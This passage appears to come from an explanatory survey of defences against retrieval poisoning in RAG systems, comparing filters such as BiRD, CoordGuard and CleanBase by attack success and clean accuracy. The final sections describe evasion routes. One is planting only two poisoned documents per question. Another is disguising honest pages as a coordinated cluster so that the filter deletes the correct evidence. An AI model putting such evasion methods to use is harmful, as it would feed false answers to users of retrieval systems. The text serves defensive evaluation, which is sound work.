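A passage with a relevance of 0.8 scores 8 if its agreement is 0.9 and 1 if its agreement is 0.2. BiRD removes every passage that scores above a threshold, which Gao and colleagues set to 2.5.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success among exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
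| SeCon-RAG | not reported | 40.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| GRADA | not reported | 24.5% |
| BiRD | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removing | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, gated | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The ranking depends on how much clean accuracy an operator will give up. BiRD and the simple version of CoordGuard perform almost equally well. CoordGuard's gated version and TrustRAG's first stage are also close, although another setting of the gate beat TrustRAG on both measures (30.2% and 26.7%). CoordGuard's clearest advantage is over BiRD at high accuracy. When Li and colleagues adjusted both to a clean accuracy of about 30%, the attack succeeded on 48% of the questions with BiRD and on 27% to 30% with CoordGuard.

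The figures for SeCon-RAG and GRADA are less reliable. Li and colleagues' version of SeCon-RAG keeps the more coherent of two clusters, which in this attack is usually the coalition. Si and colleagues describe nearly the reverse, saying that their method removes passages that cluster too tightly. Their printed formulas, read literally, remove the loosely clustered ones, which may have caused the confusion. For GRADA, Li and colleagues describe α as a weight that rewards closeness to the question, while in the original it is a penalty. The table shows their result with α = 0, which avoids this problem but also leaves out GRADA's most effective feature. With α = 1, the attack succeeded on 35.2% of the questions.

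The team that ran the comparison also chose the attack and had invented one of the defences. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, which used different settings and five poisoned passages, BiRD lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 83–93% without a defence to 6–30%.

### Scanning the whole collection

All these filters work on the few passages retrieved for one question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, search the whole collection for coalitions before anyone asks anything:

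1. Connect every document to its most similar neighbours.
2. Take a sample of these connections and calculate the mean and standard deviation of their similarity. Delete every connection that is not above the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. Remove every group of at least three documents that are all still connected to each other.

If the average similarity were 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the operator set the cutoff three standard deviations above the average, only connections above 0.85 would remain.

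On HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%. The scan adds no time to answering a question, and it can find a coalition even if only one of its members would have reached the context. But an operator can't use it on the live web, because it needs access to the whole collection, and new documents can complete a group that was previously too small to notice.

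An attacker can avoid forming a group of three by planting only two documents per question. Jin and colleagues report that some attacks using fewer or less similar documents largely evade the scan but succeed less often. An attacker may accept this lower success rate, because in Zou and colleagues' experiment, attacks with two poisoned passages out of five still succeeded on 76% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

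False alarms also matter more at this scale. In a collection of 2.7 million documents, a false positive rate of 1% would delete about 27,000 honest documents, perhaps to catch 500 poisoned ones. Jin and colleagues found that when CoordGuard's counterpart removed honest documents by mistake, answers changed little because other documents contained the same information. Such backup is less likely for a subject covered in only three similar pages.

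### Honest pages that look coordinated

The roles in the five-passage example could also be reversed. Suppose passages 1, 2 and 3 are honest news reports about Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, and passage 5 is a false page that names Tim Cook. The three reports would use the same names, dates and quotations, so their similarities could be exactly those in the table. CoordGuard would then delete all three and leave the false page for the reader.

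Embeddings contain more information than votes, but the same symmetry limits filters that use them. If an honest group and a coalition have the same similarities, the filter must treat them alike. The defence works only to the extent that coalitions are usually more tightly clustered than honest groups, and the measured difference is modest. CoordGuard scores an attacked question higher than an ordinary one 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% for guessing.

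Honest pages resemble each other most when they describe the same event or entity, or come from the same original. Li and colleagues found that for 80% of the questions from Natural Questions on which the simple version of CoordGuard had lowered accuracy, the group it deleted contained the only passages that supported the correct answer. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1%, so removing copies first would not have solved the problem.

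On HotpotQA, the same filter reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. HotpotQA questions combine facts from different articles, so the evidence from honest sources is probably more spread out. It is probably less spread out for questions about a single recent event, which people often use search tools to answer.

An attacker could exploit this by replacing two of three false pages with pages that repeat the correct answer in words close to an honest report, and wording the remaining false page differently. The filter would then remove the tight group of pages that give the correct answer. None of Li and colleagues' stress tests covers this attack. A voting defence would handle it easily, because the attacker would be adding votes for the correct answer.
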